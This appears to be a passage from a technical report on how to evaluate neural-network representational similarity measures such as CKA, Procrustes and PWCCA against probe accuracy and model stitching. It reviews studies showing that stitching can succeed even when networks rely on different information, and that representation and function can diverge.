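In both kinds of test, researchers compare a similarity measure with an outside standard, usually accuracy, and count disagreement as the measure's error. This is fair only if they can measure function independently, if accuracy captures it, and if a good similarity measure should follow function. All three assumptions can be disputed. The main alternative to accuracy is stitching, which joins parts of two networks, but it also has faults.

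### How independent is a probe?

A probe uses the same matrix as the similarity measure, so the two are not fully independent. Harvey and colleagues proved that CKA averages the agreement between linear readouts, so some correlation between CKA and probe accuracy follows from the definitions alone. The test still isn't circular, because CKA averages over all possible targets, while a probe has only one. On BERT, CKA responds slowly as components are deleted, which shows how far it can diverge from probe accuracy.

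A linear probe can also miss information that the network uses. Suppose two neurons each take the value 1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they match. No linear classifier gets more than three of the four combinations right, but a network with another hidden layer after these neurons can get all four.

The accuracy of the whole network avoids both problems. But it also reflects the later layers, so a difference in accuracy between two networks need not come from the layer we are comparing.

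### Equal accuracy, different errors

Suppose two classifiers each label 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly, so the accuracy gap between them is zero. They behave identically on this set if they give the same wrong answers on the same 100 photographs, but they disagree on 200 if their errors fall on entirely different photographs.

For accuracies *a* and *b*, the share *D* of inputs on which two classifiers disagree satisfies

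$$|a-b|\;\le\; D\;\le\;(1-a)+(1-b)$$

The upper limit holds because at least one of the two classifiers must be wrong whenever they disagree. Two sentiment probes with 80 percent accuracy, like the one on the intact BERT layer, could disagree on up to 40 percent of sentences. Two networks with 96 percent accuracy could disagree on at most 8 percent of inputs, so accuracy is a better standard for very accurate networks.

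The gap in accuracy between two classifiers is a lower bound on how often their predictions differ. A large gap proves that they differ in function, but they may also differ when the gap is zero. It is therefore fair to penalise a measure for a small distance when the gap is large, but it may be unfair to penalise it for a large distance when the gap is zero. ReSi partly avoids this problem by comparing predicted class probabilities.

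Two networks can make identical predictions for different reasons. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) gives the example of two networks that classify birds, one by shape and the other by plumage. Such networks might agree on every photograph in a test set but disagree about a bird with a familiar shape and unfamiliar colours.

### Testing many functions

Ding and colleagues reply by testing many functions and accepting moderate correlations on each, but their own set is small. Across its six language benchmarks, Spearman's rho averages 0.580 for Procrustes, 0.557 for CKA and 0.544 for PWCCA. Without the component-deletion benchmark, Procrustes averages 0.523 and CKA 0.518, so most of Procrustes' lead over CKA comes from that benchmark.

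All six benchmarks also use accuracy. More accuracy benchmarks would separate the two classifiers with different errors only if they covered narrower sets of inputs, such as photographs taken at night, on which the classifiers might score 95 and 80 percent. If each set contained a single input, the list of accuracies would record exactly which inputs each classifier gets right. HANS is a step in this direction because it isolates sentence pairs on which a shortcut fails. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a handful of functions and suggest adding others, such as modularity and the ability to learn new tasks quickly.

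Expecting only moderate correlations makes the scores harder to interpret, because a rho of 0.5 could come from a poor measure or from a good one on a narrow benchmark. The scores can rank measures on the same benchmark, but no particular score shows that a measure is good enough.

### Two ways to stitch networks together

Stitching replaces the probe with part of a real network. Let $f_{\le i}$ be the first *i* layers of one network (the sender) and $g_{>j}$ the layers after layer *j* of another (the receiver). Researchers freeze both parts and join them with a simple map *T*, which gives the stitched network

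$$x\;\mapsto\; g_{>j}\big(T(f_{\le i}(x))\big)$$

The usual score is the stitched network's accuracy divided by the receiver's. If the receiver is 94 percent accurate and the stitched network 89.3 percent, the score is 0.95. The map is normally affine (a linear map plus a constant) and applies identically at every image position or token, because a more powerful map could solve the task by itself.

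Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, distinguished two ways of finding *T*. Task loss matching trains it by gradient descent so that the stitched network does well on the task. Direct matching ignores the task and makes the transformed activations as close as possible to the receiver's own activations at layer *j*:

$$\min_T\;\big\|T(f_{\le i}(x))-g_{\le j}(x)\big\|$$

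For an affine map, this is ordinary least squares. If *T* must be a rotation or reflection, it is the Procrustes problem. Direct matching gives two scores, the stitched network's accuracy and the error left over from the fit.

Csiszárik and colleagues stitched corresponding layers of convolutional networks that differed only in initialisation. On ResNet-20, task loss matching almost fully preserved accuracy, while direct matching caused accuracy to collapse at several layers. The worst result for task loss matching in their experiments was about 80 percent of the receiver's accuracy. They also found that well-performing stitches could have different CKA scores. This could mean that CKA responds to unimportant differences, or that a trained stitch hides important ones.

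### The trained stitch and its unusual activations

Balogh and Jelasity found strong evidence for the second explanation. They used stitching for layer identification on CIFAR-10, both between networks and within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. The last row of the table shows the score for always picking the same layer.

| Method | Own network, ResNet-18 | Own network, ViT-Ti | Other network, ResNet-18 | Other network, ViT-Ti |
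|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, stitched accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, fitting error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Always the same layer | 12.5% | 8.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Task loss matching picked the right layer within the same network for only 51 of 80 ResNet blocks and 29 of 120 transformer blocks, whereas CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes made no mistakes on this easy test. When a layer is stitched to itself, the identity map reproduces the original network exactly. Even when Balogh and Jelasity started training from that map, other layers often ended up with higher scores than the layer itself.

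Near ties may account for some of these errors. Many distant layers scored about as well as the correct one, so tiny differences in accuracy could decide which came first. A near tie is a less strange result than a layer scoring as very unlike itself, but a score that is equally high for distant layers still does little to help compare them.

Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the trained map was producing activations unlike any the receiver normally has, so they trained a detector for each layer to distinguish its normal activations from those produced by unrelated images. They applied the detectors to the stitched activations and reported the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 means the detector cannot tell stitched activations from normal ones and 1 means it separates them completely. Task loss matching gave values close to 1 for many pairs of layers, even when the stitched network was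 very accurate. The main exceptions were early layers stitched to themselves or to their counterparts. When direct matching gave high accuracy, the activations looked normal.

An affine map can make the stitched network accurate even if its outputs don't resemble the receiver's normal activations. Suppose the sender groups its activations into ten tight clusters, one per class, whose centres are linearly independent. Some linear map carries those centres to any ten points we choose in the receiver's activation space. If the receiver assigns each point to the right class, the stitched network will be accurate. (The argument is exact only for layers without spatial positions, because elsewhere the same map has to work at every position.) In this case, high accuracy shows that the sender separates the classes, which a probe could have shown more easily.

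An earlier paper, *Model Stitching*, reported unexpectedly high accuracy from stitching in small ResNets. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from a randomly initialised network as a control, to see how much of the performance comes from training the stitch. If a random sender scores 0.90, a trained sender's 0.95 is only a small improvement.

Balogh and Jelasity still consider task loss matching suitable as evidence that two layers are *not* functionally similar. Smith and colleagues disagree, because a stitch may fail simply because training did not find a good map. Both points are reasonable, but trained stitches succeed so easily that a failure that persists across several starting points would be more informative than a success.

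### Direct matching on the two tests

Balogh and Jelasity also ran direct matching through their sensitivity and specificity tests. The table gives Kendall's tau for its two scores.

| Dataset and network | Sensitivity, stitched accuracy | Sensitivity, fitting error | Specificity, stitched accuracy | Specificity, fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.790 | 0.658 | 0.857 | 0.876 |
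| CIFAR-10, ViT-Ti | 0.745 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.664 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.890 | 0.901 |
| SVHN, ViT-Ti | 0.672 | 0.719 | 0.742 | 0.290 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 0.810 | 0.663 | 0.856 | ≈ 0 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Ti | 0.776 | 0.774 | 0.791 | 0.491 |

Stitched accuracy does well on both tests. It averages 0.76 for sensitivity, slightly above PWCCA, and 0.82 for specificity, about the same as CKA. None of the three standard measures scores near the top on both.

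The fitting error is much less reliable. Its specificity score is not statistically significant on the ImageNet ResNets, although the printed "≈ 0" can stand for a modest correlation. The same score is excellent on the two smaller ResNet datasets, so the problem is not with convolutional networks in general.

I think the comparison unfairly favours stitched accuracy. The benchmark's standard is probe accuracy on the labels that the receiver learned to predict. If a layer has lost the information that separates the classes, both its probe accuracy and its stitched accuracy must fall. CKA, PWCCA and Procrustes are computed only from activations, not from the receiver's later layers or the labels. Stitched accuracy does much worse than CKA on both architectures in layer identification, which does not reward agreement with probe accuracy.

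### Networks that use different information

Smith and colleagues tested whether a successful stitch shows that two networks use similar information. They gave each digit class in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, its own background colour, so that either shape or colour was enough to identify the class. They trained some ResNet-18 networks to classify by shape and others by colour, then stitched them together at five depths. With the colour networks as senders and a shape network as the receiver, the stitched networks were more accurate than the receiver alone at every depth.

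This result isn't conclusive, because a network trained on colour may still pass on some information about shape. Smith and colleagues therefore removed the digits. They trained and tested the stitch on plain coloured images, with an ordinary greyscale MNIST network as the receiver. The receiver was 99.0 percent accurate on digits, while the stitched network was 100 percent accurate on colours. The stitched network could score higher because ten plain colours are easier to separate than ten handwritten digits.

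They then replaced the sender with artificial activations. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and added noise to each to create 6,000 activations per class. These stitched into the shape network just as successfully. The argument about cluster centres explains why this is possible, at least just before the final classifier. Smith and colleagues obtained similar results on larger problems, including when they stitched a network trained to recognise bird songs into an ImageNet network.

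The experiments with plain colours and noise show that the receiver's original task does little to limit what a trained stitch can feed it. A defender of stitching could say that these experiments misuse the method, because the stitch and the receiver normally have the same task. But the first experiment, which followed normal practice, gave the same high scores. Stitching can show that a receiver is able to use a representation, but not that the representation contains the information the receiver originally used.

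### Stitching with inputs that one network cannot distinguish

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a way to detect such differences. For each training image *x*, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the stitching layer are almost the same as for *x*. The resulting image, $x'$, may look nothing like *x*. They train the stitch on these artificial images and test it on real ones.

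Suppose the sender classifies by colour and the receiver by digit shape. Starting from a red image $x$ of a zero, the procedure could produce red noise $x'$ with no digit. The receiver's response to that noise will usually be wrong for a zero, so a stitch trained to reproduce it will do badly on real images. If both networks ignored the same differences, the receiver would respond to $x'$ as it does to $x$, and the stitch would work.

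The training target has to come from the receiver. If we used the original labels, the sender's activations and the target would both be almost the same for *x* and $x'$, so changing the images would make no difference. Athanasiadis and colleagues consider three suitable targets. The receiver's output probabilities can be too loose a target, and its activations at the stitching layer can be too strict, since they include directions that don't affect the later layers. The third target, which they introduce, is the receiver's activations at the stitching layer and at every later layer except the output.

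With this method, networks that use different cues no longer look misleadingly similar. Networks trained to resist adversarial inputs (images altered slightly to cause errors) are also less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies suggested. The experiments use ResNet-18 on small images, and Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that they have only intuitive expectations, not an objective standard, for judging a stitching method. Two networks that use the same cues in real photographs could also get a low score, because the artificial images are unlike anything in the receiver's training data and the networks might respond to them differently.

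### One function, many representations

The remaining assumption is that a good measure should follow function at all. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, prove that representation and function can come apart in both directions. They study a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity:

$$h=W_1x,\qquad \hat y=W_2h$$

The next layer's weights $W_2$ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden representation *h*, so *h* can change while every output stays the same. Changing $W_2$ alone changes the output but not *h*.

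The table compares a small network with three altered versions to show the effect on the similarity measures. The original network has two uncorrelated hidden neurons, each with variance 1, and its output is their sum.

| Change to the network | Output | CKA distance | Procrustes distance | Mean CCA distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply one neuron by 10 and divide its output weight by 10 | unchanged | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0 |
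| Add an uncorrelated neuron with variance 100 and output weight 0 | unchanged | 0.99 | 1.72 | 0 |
| Make the output the difference between the neurons | uncorrelated with the original | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No measure computed from hidden activations can detect the third change. All three measures fail if we judge them by the network's output, but they are right if we judge them by a newly trained probe, because a probe gets exactly the same information from both versions of the network.

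Braun and colleagues describe every pair of weight matrices that solves a given training task as well as possible. In most of these solutions, the hidden representation can take almost any form. In one, the hidden activations form an elephant when plotted as points. But if we also require the hidden activations and output weights to be as small as possible, the representation is fixed up to rotation, and the training data determine the table of dot products between the inputs' hidden activations. The same holds, with a different table, if we instead require the smallest possible weights.

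How much this matters for the two tests depends on which solutions training produces. Braun and colleagues show that neither good performance on new data nor resistance to noisy inputs forces a network towards the constrained solutions. Noise in the weights does. When it is suitably scaled, the average error rises with

$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2$$

where the columns of *X* are the inputs. (This is the transpose of the arrangement used elsewhere in this report.) The extra neuron in the second row of the table would raise this sum a great deal without helping the task, so a network that had to tolerate noisy weights would not keep it.

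The proof covers only linear networks. To check a nonlinear one, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons on MNIST, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted class for every training image stayed the same. However, they had to engineer this representation, whereas training from small initial weights had produced one that reflected the task. Networks trained in the same way from different seeds may therefore vary much less than the proof shows is possible, so the specificity test is more reasonable for them than for networks trained by different methods.

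### When similar representations guarantee similar function

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* appears to contradict half of this result. It proves that representational similarity is sufficient for functional similarity, though not necessary. Let $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ be two representations of an input *X*. They are representationally similar if each contains all the information about *X* that the other does:

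$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0$$

Here $I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)$ is the information that $Z_2$ adds about *X* when we already have $Z_1$. Functional similarity is the same condition with a task label *Y* in place of *X*. If *X* determines *Y*, two representations with the same information about *X* must also have the same information about *Y*. The reverse is false, because two networks may have the same information about *Y* even if only one of them keeps the background colour, which the task doesn't require.

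Both proofs hold because they define function differently. Braun and colleagues define it as the network's actual output, which depends on its output weights. The usable-information paper defines it as what the best possible readout could predict from the representation. Changing the output from a sum to a difference therefore changes the function in the first sense but not in the second. According to both papers, networks can perform the same task with different representations.

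Braun and colleagues judge similarity by comparing tables of dot products, which change when we stretch a neuron's activations. The usable-information definition lets us undo the stretch, because it requires only that we can recover each representation from the other. A practical version of this definition limits the maps we may use. The original and stretched layers are equivalent if it allows affine maps, but not if it allows only rotations.

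Probe accuracy fits the usable-information definition, because researchers train a new readout for each representation. Accuracy on HANS and CIFAR-10C fits the definition used by Braun and colleagues, because it depends on the network's own later layers. Two networks could have identical activations in layer 6 on every input and still differ in HANS accuracy. A measure would be correct to give them a distance of zero at that layer, but this would lower its correlation with differences in accuracy. This may have lowered some of the whole-network scores, especially for early layers.

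The usable-information paper also shows that if two representations are functionally similar for a detailed task, they are similar for any coarser task derived from it, provided the permitted readouts can combine the detailed classes. In its test on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broader groups, stitching scores were, with rare exceptions, at least as high for the broad groups as for the detailed classes. A probe with many detailed classes is therefore a stricter check than one with a few broad classes, although it still covers only one family of tasks.

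Sufficiency is guaranteed only when similarity is exact. In the earlier four-component example, deleting the smallest component reduced a sentiment probe to chance, but the best linear reconstruction of the intact layer would still have an $R^2$ of 0.97. The score can therefore be only slightly below 1 even when a layer has completely lost a function.
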